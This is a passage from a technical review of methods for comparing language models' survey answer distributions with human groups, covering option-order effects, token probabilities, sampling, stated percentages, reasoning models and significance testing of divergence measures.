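Tests without correct answers find larger order effects in some current models. In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) asked four models to choose which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. Yazan presented each pair in both orders, with reasoning turned off. Swapping the options reversed nearly half of the clear choices by Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, but only about 19% of those by GPT-5.6 Terra. Some reversals are expected when the two qualities are about equally attractive. Even so, a survey that asked Claude Sonnet 5 each question in only one order would partly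 have measured the effect of that order.

The effect of option order can also vary by topic within the same model. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) randomised the order of policy choices for models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On two-option arms control questions, the GPT model chose the second option 61.8% of the time and the Claude model 54.7%, while the Gemini model showed no significant preference for either position. On questions about acquiring nuclear weapons, none of the three models showed a significant preference. Finding no order effect on one set of questions is therefore weak evidence that there is none on another.

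### Newer models often err in the other direction

Newer models still show order bias, but near-uniform answers are much less common among them. Many tuned models now vary their answers too little, which reverses the effect on group rankings. The table compares a model that answers 50/50 with one that always gives the group's most common answer. Each cell shows KL divergence in nats, with total variation distance in brackets.

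| Model's answers | Group split 60/40 | Group split 90/10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50/50 | 0.02 (0.1) | 0.51 (0.4) |
| Always the most common answer | 0.51 (0.4) | 0.11 (0.1) |

The second model seems to represent the more united group better, again because one group is more divided than the other. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose Wasserstein distance from people was larger on questions where people's answers had higher entropy. They compared questions rather than groups, but the arithmetic is the same.

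*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* provides more recent evidence from option probabilities, the same kind of reading as in the census study. For its four small tuned models, it calculated a collision ratio:

R = chance that two of the model's answers match / chance that two group members' answers match

A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers are as varied as the group's, and a higher ratio means that they are less varied. In a group that splits 60/40, two people give the same answer 52% of the time, so a model that always gives the same answer has a ratio of 1.92. Before any training on survey data, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, depending on the survey. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, was close to 1. Unlike the models in the census study, none of the four typically gave more varied answers than people. A preference for a particular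 letter or position could still explain some of the repetition, unless the researcher averages over answer orders.

Text answers can be even more concentrated. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o repeatedly answer the same OpinionQA questions as the same personas, and the entropy of its answers averaged 9% of the maximum. In 80 of the 100 persona-question pairs, one answer made up more than 90% of the responses.

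Newer base models have changed less, but the larger ones do respond to content. In *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), the best base model's option probabilities were about 16% closer to people's answers than a uniform baseline, measured by total variation distance. The SimBench prompts described the group in question, unlike the standard census prompts.

The census study's description of models as near-uniform is therefore out of date for many tuned models, but its warning about group rankings still applies. Researchers can check a ranking by recomputing it for two baselines that use no information about how groups differ: one that answers uniformly and one that always gives the whole public's most common answer. If either baseline produces much the same ranking as the model, the ranking is poor evidence that the model shares the opinions of the groups at the top.

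## Three ways to read an answer distribution from a model

The census study calculated answer distributions from the probabilities models assigned to each option, and these distributions were nearly uniform. Jang and colleagues instead collected GPT-4o's written replies, which hardly varied. This difference comes partly from the models, but the method may also contribute. Researchers can read the probabilities of a model's next token, collect many answers, or ask the model to state percentages. The same model can look close to a group by one method and worse than a uniform baseline by another.

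### How each method works

**Token probabilities.** Santurkar and colleagues used this method for OpinionQA. Where several tokens can stand for the same option, the researcher adds up their probabilities before rescaling. Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, write the share of option j as

p̂(j) = Σ p(t) over tokens t that mean j / Σ p(t) over tokens t that mean any option

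Suppose that on the safety question a model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.06, 0.48, 0.06 and 0, and gives the other 0.40 to words such as "Sure". Rescaling the letter probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0, which no longer shows that the model put 0.40 on other words.

Reading token probabilities takes one call per question, but the provider has to reveal them. OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens, according to *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025), and Anthropic's returned none when Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto tested its models in 2024. Longer answers also require more computation. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) needed a distribution over 300 airports, whose codes can take several tokens each, and estimated that using token probabilities would require 300 to 900 computations per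 distribution.

**Samples.** To estimate the probability of option j, the researcher asks the same question n times and divides the number of answers that mean j by n. This works with any model, but the results depend on the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. At temperature τ, the model draws each token t with a probability proportional to p(t)^(1/τ), where p(t) is the probability it computed for that token. At 1, it uses the computed probabilities unchanged. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely token, and above 1 the choices become more even. If every reply is a single option letter and the temperature is 1, repeated sampling estimates the token probabilities, with some chance error. Sampling and reading the token probabilities then both measure what the model would answer in the role the prompt gives it.

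To make fewer requests, one can instead ask the model for many answers in one reply, such as a string of 30 letters. This is very different from asking 30 times.

**Stated percentages.** The model writes out a share for each option, such as "A: 40%, B: 30%". This takes one call and no access to probabilities. The usual prompts ask about other people. For example, SimBench, the benchmark by Hu and colleagues, uses "Estimate what percentage of your group would choose each option". The result is therefore an estimate of a group's answers, which could be accurate even if the model itself would answer differently. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review, calls these figures "numeric reports from a language model".

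| Method | What it measures | Needs token probabilities | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | what the model would answer | yes | one |
| Repeated answers | what the model would answer | no | many |
| List in one reply | the model's written imitation of a group | no | one |
| Stated percentages | the model's estimate of a group | no | one |

### When the first token is not the answer

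Reading the next token assumes that the model begins with its answer. Chat models may instead begin with a pleasantry or decline to answer, and rescaling the small probabilities left for the option letters then produces what looks like a confident opinion. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six tuned models 414 OpinionQA items, each in ten option orders, and compared the likeliest option letter with the choice in the model's written reply. The two disagreed up to 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, but the rate fell to 13.3% for the largest.

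Refusals caused much of the mismatch. The smallest Llama 2 model wrote out a refusal to about half of the questions. Santurkar and colleagues would miss such replies in their refusal rates because they count only the answer letter for "Refused".

The format of the prompt also affected the first token more than the written answer. When the instructions included a made-up example ending in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's most likely letter was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were more evenly spread. In five of the six models, shuffling the options changed the written answers less than the first tokens. *Look at the Text* (2024), a follow-up study, also found written answers more robust, except in a model whose first tokens matched its written answers.

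Researchers can try to repair the method by adding "My answer is" before reading the token, or by blocking every token that isn't an option. Ahnert and colleagues tested eight methods, including both repairs, using ten open models to simulate individual respondents to American and German political surveys. On all three questions about how people voted, both repairs improved the predictions less than making the model write one of the valid options. Written choices were also more stable when the researchers changed the labels and order of the options. For the largest models, agreement between a model's own answers was 0.74 for written choices and 0.27 for plain first tokens, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

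### A biased coin

A model might do badly on opinion questions because it lacks information about the group, so *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* tests models on a task that doesn't require any. The prompt tells the model to simulate a coin that lands heads with probability p. The token probability of "H" should therefore be p, but it was often far from that. The model came much closer when it wrote a sequence of 30 flips or stated the percentages.

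Jang and colleagues found a more extreme version in GPT-4o. They told it to answer A with probability 70% and B with 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so it was responding to the instruction but always choosing the likelier answer. On some of their tasks, the log probabilities of the two likeliest tokens differed by more than 14 nats, making one over a million times as likely as the other. A 70/30 split needs a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 nats. Since temperature divides the difference, a researcher would have to set it to about 17 to get that split, and the interface allows 2 at most.

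Some later models have the same problem. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 every time. GPT-5.4 did better. Its most common number, 73, made up only 11% of its answers, and in one run on the 70/30 task it gave the likelier answer 77% of the time.

All these models succeeded when they could write a list of 20 answers in one reply, but the lists weren't random samples. GPT-4o's ten lists for each task were in almost the same order, and its coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. Lists of one were as inaccurate as single answers, while lists of five were much more accurate. The model seems to compose a list with the right proportions, which makes listing closer to stating percentages than to answering repeatedly.

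### Political opinions and taste in books

Meister and colleagues then compared the methods on real opinions. They used 100 contentious OpinionQA items with six American groups (Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and White people), and 100 GlobalOpinionQA items on which countries disagree strongly. To cover a less political subject, they also built a data set called NYT Book Opinions. For it, 346 people each read summaries of 26 books, drawn from 235 on a New York Times list, and rated from 1 to 4 how likely they were to read each book.

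They steered the models in two ways. In persona steering, they asked the model for an answer from a group, such as Democrats. In few-shot steering, they also gave it the group's real answer distributions on five similar questions. The table gives the average total variation distance over both kinds of steering and all three data sets. The models are now old, so the figures are best used to compare methods.

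| Model | Stated percentages | List of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The uniform baseline scored 0.363. Every model beat it when it stated percentages or wrote a list, but every model with available token probabilities did worse than the baseline when measured by those probabilities. GPT-4 was the second-best model by stated percentages and the worst by token probabilities.

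The token distances are large partly because the probabilities are concentrated on one answer. If a model always gives the same answer, its total variation distance is 1 minus the share of the group that gives that answer. For GPT-4, a distance of 0.550 would then mean that, on average, 45% of the group gave the same answer as the model. Even a randomly chosen member of the group who always repeated their own answer would have an average distance of 0.70 on the safety question. A large token distance therefore shows that a model's answers don't vary as a group's do, but not that its opinion is unusual.

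The paper lists a score of 0.712 for another baseline, which always gives the group's most common answer. This figure seems to omit the ½ in the definition of total variation. If the ½ were included, the most common answer would have an average share of only 29%. With four options, such groups would be so evenly split that the uniform baseline would score far below 0.363. Halving the figure gives 0.356. If that is right, GPT-4's token probabilities did worse than this baseline, so they must often have favoured an answer other than the group's most common one.

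### The gap between knowing and simulating

Meister and colleagues define a knowledge-to-simulation gap to measure how much accuracy a model loses when it has to produce answers instead of describing them:

gap = D(listed answers) / D(stated percentages) − 1

Here D is the average divergence. The gap ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 44% for Claude 3 Opus, with GPT-4 at 21%. A small gap isn't necessarily good. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the smallest gap because its stated percentages were the least accurate, and its lists were further from people's answers than GPT-4's were.

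The list length may also contribute, since 30 answers drawn at random from the right distribution would miss it by about 0.115 on average. But a model that composes its list to fit the proportions could get within about 0.03 on a four-option question. More importantly, if the lists are really descriptions, this gap understates the loss. With token probabilities in place of lists, GPT-4's gap would be 140% (0.550/0.229 − 1).

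Temperature scaling can remove some of the excess concentration from token probabilities. It raises each option's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1, as in sampling, but the researcher chooses τ to fit human data. With τ = 2, a 90/10 split becomes 75/25. Scaling reduced GPT-4's distance to the human answers from 0.550 to 0.273. It doesn't change which options are likelier, so GPT-4's original probabilities must have contained information about the groups that the concentration had hidden.

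Meister and colleagues chose τ separately for each data set and kind of steering by minimising the distance to the true answers, so a researcher without human data couldn't choose it this way. The fit for Llama 3 70B also looks wrong. Its distance after scaling was 0.469, but a very high τ makes any distribution almost uniform, and a uniform distribution has a distance of about 0.363, so the best fit should do no worse than that.

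### Steering, stereotypes and human guesses

Few-shot steering beat persona steering for every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo. Personas also led to stereotyped answers. When five models imitated Democrats, on average 13% of their answers were "very unlikely" to read a given book and 25% were "very likely". Among real Democrats, the figures were 33% and 12%. Adding examples of Democrats' actual answers greatly reduced the difference.

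Naming a group had less room to improve the match on books than on politics. Before any steering, the models' stated percentages on books were 0.21 to 0.27 away from the human shares. GPT-4's stated percentages on OpinionQA were 0.400 away without a named group and 0.181 away with one. The paper concludes that steering is harder on books because the match improved less there, but it started from a better match. The human shares for books are also rough, since only about 18 members of each group rated each book. If a group's true opinions were evenly spread over the four ratings, even a perfect estimate would miss the recorded shares by about 0.16.

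To see how well people do at the same task, Meister and colleagues paid crowd workers to estimate groups' answers on OpinionQA and the books. They left out GlobalOpinionQA because the workers couldn't be expected to know other countries well. The workers' estimates were off by 0.250 on average, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4's stated percentages and 0.259 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between their own group and other groups.

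The researchers don't consider this a good result for the models, since people are known to misjudge the opinions of the opposite party and nobody would accept their guesses as a survey. That is a fair objection to replacing a survey with a model. It also helps clarify what the stated percentages measure, because the crowd workers answered each question themselves before estimating the group's answers, and the two are clearly different.

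### Studies that favour sampling

The percentages a model states are not always the closest match to human answers. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo judge whether texts were offensive, abusive or hateful. They sampled ten answers per text at three temperatures, read token probabilities, and compared the results of both methods with distributions the model stated directly. The table gives the total variation distance from the human annotators.

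| Texts | Share on which people all agreed | Stated | Sampled | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About Brexit | 69% | 0.36 | 0.12–0.13 | 0.13 |
| Conversations | 86% | 0.20 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.08 |
| Several domains | 42% | 0.36 | 0.22–0.26 | 0.24 |

The ranges cover three temperatures, from near 0 to 2, so temperature mattered much less than whether the model estimated people's answers or answered the question itself. Pavlovic and Poesio attribute the advantage of sampling mainly to the texts on which all the annotators agreed. Suppose a model always answers "no" but estimates that 80% of people would. If everybody says no, its answers have a distance of 0 and its estimate has a distance of 0.2. If only 55% of people say no, the distances are 0.45 and 0.25. Meister and colleagues chose questions on which groups or countries disagree, which may partly explain why they got the opposite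 result. The annotator data are also limited, with between two and eight people per text.

Lee and colleagues compared sampling with token probabilities on items where people judge whether one sentence follows from another. With the same prompt, the Jensen–Shannon distance for text-davinci-003 was 0.334 by sampling and 0.330 by token probabilities, as expected if sampling draws from those probabilities. But for Stable Vicuna it was 0.504 by sampling and 0.328 by token probabilities, perhaps because that model often wrote something other than an option number.

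Sampling also allowed the researchers to ask for the option's name instead of its number. This lowered the distance for OPT-IML-Max 30B from 0.280 to 0.233 but raised it for text-davinci-002 from 0.279 to 0.315. The researchers conclude that the best method depends on the model. The figures suggest that much of this variation comes from the prompts.

Hu and colleagues checked the choice of method again before running SimBench, which covers opinions, moral dilemmas and other human behaviour. For every tuned model they tested, stated percentages scored much better than token probabilities, which often did much worse than a uniform baseline. Base models did reasonably well on token probabilities. SimBench therefore reads base models by token probabilities and tuned ones by stated percentages. This uses the method that best suits each type of model, but comparing a base model with its tuned version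 then changes both the training and the reading method, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to training alone.

Ahnert and colleagues found that making the model write one valid option predicted individuals' answers best on most of the surveys. Asking it for the probability that each individual would choose each option, then averaging over individuals, matched group answers best.

### Models that reason first

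Models that write out reasoning before they answer make the first token useless, since it belongs to the reasoning. Ahnert and colleagues read the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning, but this changes what the number means. If r is a chain of reasoning, the probability of answer a to question x is

p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(a | x, r)

Reading the token probabilities after one chain of reasoning gives only p(a | x, r), the probability of an answer given that chain. If the chain argued for "somewhat safe", the probability of that answer is probably close to 1. A model could argue for "somewhat safe" half the time and "very safe" the other half, and each reading would still put nearly all the probability on one answer. To estimate the model's overall answer distribution, the researcher has to average over many chains, which takes as many calls as ordinary sampling.

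Reasoning can also change the answers themselves. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that prompting models for explicit reasoning narrowed their answer distributions and made them match human survey answers less closely. The paper suggests that reasoning commits the model to one justification. Stated percentages seem less sensitive to reasoning. When Hu and colleagues tested four models on SimBench with more reasoning, two scored slightly higher and two slightly lower.

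When a provider hides token probabilities, researchers often switch to sampling for that model only. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) reads token probabilities where it can and otherwise takes ten samples at temperature 1. The two methods should agree on average if the model answers with a bare number. But if a model gives an answer 5% of the time, ten samples have about a 60% chance of missing it, so answers from the sampled models may appear less varied than those from the others.

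A fourth method is available for models whose weights are public. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for internal components associated with particular political parties, then measured how strongly descriptions of different voters activated them. Across six national elections, vote shares estimated from these activations were often closer to survey data than those based on next-token probabilities, though the benefit varied by country, model and party. These estimates reflect the information a model contains, which is different from what it would answer.

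### What a match with stated percentages means

Suppose a model always answers "somewhat safe" to the safety question, but when asked about the group it states the group's exact percentages of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The total variation distance from the group is 0 for the stated percentages and 0.70 for the model's own answers. A low divergence for stated percentages shows that the model can describe the group's opinions, but it is no evidence that the model's own answers resemble them.

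How accurately a model describes a group's opinions can be almost unrelated to how accurately its personas reproduce them. On 100 OpinionQA items, Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's description of the American public was 0.22 away from Pew's figures on average, compared with 0.46 for its pooled persona answers. Drawing the personas from Pew's actual respondents didn't help. Across items, the correlation between the description error and the persona error was 0.008.

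Varying the prompts brings the two readings closer. When the researchers varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona between calls, the personas' distance from Pew's figures fell to 0.36. In the two open models they checked, each model's pooled answers also moved towards its stated distribution. Some of the information in the description evidently reaches the answers, but a fixed prompt hides much of it.

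A similar gap appears in simulated experiments. *Bias Cascade* (2026) compared how well models judge the direction of a known effect on human behaviour with how well their simulated participants reproduce it. Every model scored lower on simulating than on judging. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 on judging and 0.453 on simulating.

Later studies have adopted stated percentages as a generally better reading. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses them to represent models' opinion distributions, citing the results of Meister and colleagues. But those results show only that stated percentages predict a group's answers more accurately, not that they better measure the model's own opinions. Researchers can't use distance from the group to choose the best measure of those opinions, because that distance is what they are trying to find out. Meister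 and colleagues say that token probabilities underestimate how well models can emulate groups, which is a reasonable criticism if the aim is to predict a survey. If the question is whose views a chatbot expresses to its users, its written answers are the best evidence, and a collapsed distribution may be an accurate finding.

The same distinction limits the finding by Daryani and colleagues that models from 2026 place countries near their surveyed positions. Those models stated percentages, so the study is evidence of what they can report about Japan or Jordan, but it provides little evidence of how they would answer when playing a Japanese or Jordanian respondent.

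Someone who only wants to predict a poll can use the stated percentages directly, or feed them to a random number generator to produce individual answers in the right proportions. The estimate still needs testing, because a model with access to last year's poll may simply repeat it. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* recommends using a strictly proper scoring rule to compare stated probabilities with baselines that have the same information. Under such a rule, forecasters get the best expected score only by stating the probabilities they believe. If a simple forecast from last year's figures scores as well as the model, the model has added nothing to those figures.

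## Testing a gap for statistical significance

A poll surveys only some of the people it describes, and a researcher who samples a model's answers collects only a limited number. The measured gap between the two sets of answers is therefore an estimate, and part of it is due to chance. A statistical test can show whether chance could plausibly explain the whole gap. Papers sometimes also use the test to judge whether the gap is large enough to matter, which it can't show.

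### Why a perfect match doesn't score zero

Suppose a model and a group have the same answer distribution on the safety question, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the true distance between them is zero. A researcher knows the model's distribution but has to estimate the group's by interviewing 30 of its members. Fewer than one sample in 100 will split exactly 12, 9, 6 and 3, and every other split gives a distance above zero. Because distances can't be negative, these errors never cancel, and averaging over 1,000 items doesn't reduce the upward bias.

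Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, work out the bias for total variation. A share p estimated from n people has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), and a normally distributed error is on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard errors away from zero. Adding these errors over the options and halving the total gives

expected distance of a perfect match ≈ ½ Σᵥ √( 2 P(v)(1 − P(v)) / (πn) )

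The KL divergence from the sample to the true distribution has a bias of about (k − 1)/(2n) nats, where k is the number of options. For the safety question:

| People sampled | Expected total variation | Expected KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.075 nats |
| 30 | 0.12 | 0.05 nats |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.015 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.0015 nats |

The 0.12 is close to the 0.115 that *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* reports for 30 answers drawn from real groups' distributions. If the researcher also has only m answers from the model, 1/n in the formula becomes 1/n + 1/m. With 30 answers on each side, the expected distance is then 0.17 even if the model's distribution matches the group's exactly.

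The bias is larger for small groups than for big ones, which can produce false findings. Rennard and Xypolopoulos asked eight models how groups defined by one, two or three attributes would answer 15 Pew polls, and included every group with at least 20 respondents. Groups with unusual combinations of attributes, such as Republican atheists, are small, so their recorded answers are noisy. Before the researchers accounted for this noise, the models seemed worst at these groups, as earlier research had predicted. The measured distance for Republican atheists was 0.277, of which the researchers attribute 0.099 to noise. The remaining 0.178 is less than the distance for the average typical group.

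That subtraction tends to go too far, as they acknowledge. Noise adds its full amount only when the true distance is zero. When a model is clearly wrong, sampling errors shrink the gap about as often as they widen it. For example, the narrow model from the first section, which answers "somewhat safe" 80% of the time, has a true distance of 0.5 from the group. Measured against 20 people, its distance would average 0.51, but subtracting the 0.15 in the table would leave 0.36. Their better evidence comes from groups with at least 100 respondents, which need little correction. In those groups, unusual combinations were no harder than common ones.

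The discrete energy distance from the first section, which is the sum of squared differences in share, doesn't have this problem. Noise adds the same expected amount to it whatever the true gap is, so a researcher can subtract that amount without overcorrecting.

### The test by Hong, Caldas and Liu

Hong and colleagues wanted to replace raw distances with hypothesis tests because they considered both the choice of distance measure and the cutoff for calling a value large to be arbitrary. They argue that only extreme values are easy to interpret without a baseline, and that changing the baseline can change the conclusion about the same model.

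Their null hypothesis is that the people's answers and the model's answers to a question come from the same distribution. The main statistic follows Pearson's chi-squared:

T = Σᵥ [ (H_v − n₁c_v)² / (n₁c_v) + (M_v − n₂c_v)² / (n₂c_v) ]

H_v and M_v are the numbers of people and of model answers that chose option v, n₁ and n₂ are the totals, and c_v is the option's share of all the answers combined. A permutation test estimates how large T gets by chance. It pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes T, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a larger T than the original data.

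Suppose 100 members of the group and 100 answers from the narrow model split exactly as in the safety example. T is 54, while across the shuffles it averages about 3 and exceeds 7.8 only one time in 20, so the test rejects the null hypothesis. With ten answers on each side and the same shares, T is 5.4, and about one shuffle in seven gives a value at least that large, so the test no longer rejects the null hypothesis. Total variation is 0.5 in both cases.

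As a check, Hong and colleagues also used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative shares, 0.3 in the example. The gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √((n₁ + n₂)/(n₁n₂)), which is 0.19 with 100 answers on each side. The test depends on the order of the options, an assumption the researchers had criticised in Wasserstein distance. Its usual threshold is designed for continuous measurements, so the test rejects too rarely on a scale with four or five values, which if anything makes its rejections more convincing.

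They tried both tests on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a very old model now, using 498 contentious questions from OpinionQA. They prompted it to answer as a member of a subgroup, such as someone from the Northeast. The test using the chi-squared statistic rejected the match between the model's answers and the subgroup's on at least 75% of the questions for every subgroup. The match failed for about 35% of subgroups on the least divisive questions and for nearly all of them on the most divisive ones.

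These results are good evidence that GPT-3.5-Turbo couldn't stand in for the groups, but they don't show which group it represented worst. The rejection rate depends on the size of the subgroup and on the number of model answers collected for each question, which the paper doesn't state. If a model is equally far from two subgroups, the test will reject it more often for the one with more respondents. Testing also still involves arbitrary choices, since chi-squared is one measure among many and the 5% level is a convention.

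### A significant gap can be tiny

If 50% of people and 53% of a model's answers favour a policy, the total variation distance is 0.03. The usual test divides this gap by its standard error to get z. The gap is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96.

| Answers on each side | Distance | z | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.4 | no |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 3.0 | yes |

Samples of about 5,000 are common. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey about AI, had 5,119 respondents, and a researcher can collect 5,000 answers from a model cheaply. No model matches a population exactly, so with enough data the test will find a significant gap for every model on every question. But with only 100 answers on each side, a gap of 13 points on an evenly split question isn't significant, and that doesn't show that the model matches the population.

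Counts of questions with significant differences are hard to interpret. *What Would GPT Click* (2026) compared people with simulated participants in tests of where users first click on a page. The two groups' answer distributions differed significantly on 45% of the multiple-choice follow-up questions, but their most common answers differed on 50%. So on at least 5% of the questions, the groups had different most common answers but the test found no significant difference.

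An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by taking as its null hypothesis that the gap is at least as large as a margin the researcher sets in advance. The researcher concludes that the two sides match only if the data reject this hypothesis. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends such a test for comparing experimental effects in people and models, with a typical margin of 0.01 for responses between 0 and 1. For a share near 50%, even if the people's share and the model's were identical, the test would need more than 13,000 answers on each side with that margin, or about 540 with a margin of 0.05. The margin is still a judgment about what counts as large, so Hong and colleagues' second complaint applies here too, but the researcher has to state that judgment openly.

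### Weights and independence

The formulas so far treat respondents as equally weighted, independent draws from the population. Real polls don't work like that. For one 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026) selected all the panelists in one ethnic group and only some of the others, then adjusted the weights to compensate. Unequal weights make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The usual correction is Kish's effective sample size:

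n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

If half of 1,000 respondents have weight 1 and half have weight 3, the effective sample size is 800. In the Pew polls that Rennard and Xypolopoulos used, the actual sample size was on average 1.8 to 2.0 times the effective sample size. If that ratio is 2 for the human sample, the z of 3.0 in the last table falls to about 2.4.

Weighting also changes the shares themselves. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, left the weights out of a comparison based on the American General Social Survey and the World Values Survey, after checking that they moved people's answer distributions by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of at most 0.0003 on average. On an evenly split yes-or-no question, that corresponds to a shift of about two percentage points. Rennard and Xypolopoulos report a similar effect, with weighting moving the whole public's answers by a total variation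 of 0.029 on average, and those of groups defined by two attributes by 0.053. The main results of both papers hold with or without weights, because their models' errors are much larger than these shifts. A study that reports a gap of 0.03 would need to use the weights, because weighting alone can move the answers by about that much.

Hong and colleagues also assume that the model's answers are independent. A thousand replies to the same prompt may well be independent, but they only show how the model responds to that prompt. A new wording or option order can shift the answers considerably, so using 1,000 as the sample size overstates how much the researcher knows about the model in general. It would be better to vary the prompt and treat each version as one observation.

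Collecting more simulated answers also cannot correct a model that is wrong about people. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) considers a researcher who uses simulated answers to estimate a human figure and puts a confidence interval around the estimate. Suppose 40% of real students can solve a problem but 60% of simulated ones do. With 23 simulated answers, a standard 95% interval around 60% just reaches 40%. With 1,000, the interval runs from 57% to 63% and excludes the true figure.

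Huang and colleagues therefore try the model on questions with known human results and choose the largest number of simulated answers at which the intervals still usually contain the human figure. After an adjustment for how much they widen the intervals, this number estimates how many real respondents the model is equivalent to. Unlike a p-value, it measures the size of the mismatch, and a researcher can't improve it by running the model more often. *Synthetic social data* (2025) similarly compared models with small human samples, using the World Values Survey. The average of even a very small human sample was usually closer to the population's average than the average from six models was.

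### Repeated tests

Even with a perfect model, 498 tests at the 5% level should produce about 25 false alarms. Hong and colleagues mention no correction for this, but it hardly affects their headline figure of 75%, which is more than 370 questions. A correction would matter if they wanted to identify which questions a good model gets wrong.

Chen and colleagues also ran many tests to check whether models exaggerate how well a person's group predicts each answer. They used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected proportion of false positives among the results called significant. For Claude Sonnet 4.6's single answers, all 32 results on the World Values Survey and 10 of 12 on the American survey were significant before and after the correction.

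A study that ranks groups by how far a model diverges from them also needs to test the differences between groups, because testing each group separately doesn't show whether the model agrees with some more than others. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with people who had rated how offensive texts were, using about 220,000 ratings from five data sets. The models' ratings correlated significantly with those of every demographic group. The researchers also tested the differences between the correlations, using the Holm–Bonferroni correction to limit the chance of even one false positive. Most differences were missing from some data sets or changed direction between them. Only the models' closer agreement with White than with Black raters held up in all five, and only when the researchers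 combined ratings by averaging them.

### Intervals for the distance

For most purposes, an estimate of the gap with an interval around it is more useful than a p-value. The bootstrap provides this interval without any formula. The researcher draws a sample of the same size from the original data, with replacement, recomputes the gap, and repeats this hundreds of times. The reported interval is the range of the middle 95% of the results.

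The interval's meaning depends on what the researcher resamples. Resampling respondents shows how the score might change if other people answered the same questions, while resampling questions shows how it might change with other questions on similar topics. A claim about a model's distance from Americans in general requires resampling both. When resampling respondents, the researcher has to keep each person's answers together, because a sample that happens to contain too many conservatives shifts every political question at once. Rennard and Xypolopoulos resample whole polls, since the questions in a poll share respondents and a date, but they have only 15 polls to draw from.

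When two models answer the same questions, the interval should be for the difference between their scores. Meister and colleagues give intervals of ±0.006 for both Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, whose scores are only 0.003 apart, so the order of the top two models in their ranking could easily be due to chance. Separate intervals are an imprecise test, though, because a hard question usually raises both scores. Chen and colleagues instead redraw the cases repeatedly, each time scoring a model and a baseline on the same ones. The baseline predicts the most common answer among people with the same demographics. On the American survey, Claude Sonnet 4.6's best accuracy was 0.1 points below the baseline's, with an interval from 2.8 points below to 2.2 above, so neither was clearly more accurate. On the World Values Survey, all four models were clearly worse than the baseline.

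To test whether a distance such as total variation reflects a real gap, researchers need to compare it with the distance that noise alone would produce. For a difference in averages, an interval that excludes zero suggests a real gap. But a bootstrap interval for total variation will almost always exclude zero, even if the model matches the human group perfectly, because resampling adds more noise to a quantity that can't be negative.

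### Splitting the human sample in half

The simplest way to measure that level is to divide the respondents at random into two halves and compute the distance between them. Both halves come from the same population, so any distance is noise. Rennard and Xypolopoulos did this for Pew's groups:

| Attributes that define the group | Distance between human halves | GPT-4o-mini's distance from people |
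|---|---|---|
| One | 0.079 | 0.212 |
| Two | 0.120 | 0.238 |
| Three | 0.147 | 0.269 |

Without the middle column, GPT-4o-mini would seem to get much worse as groups become more specific, but much of the increase in its error may be noise. The comparison also favors the model. Each half has only half the people, and both halves are noisy, so the distance between them is about twice what a perfect model would score against the full sample. GPT-5.5's error was 34–38% lower than GPT-4o-mini's on the two polls they shared, but every model's error was still well above the noise level.

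Splitting the sample also works for other scores. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 simulate the 1,271 people who answered a Baltimore survey in 2025. They registered its predictions for 22 new questions before 1,161 people answered them in 2026, so the model can't have memorised the results. One task was to rank the questions by how differently two groups would answer.

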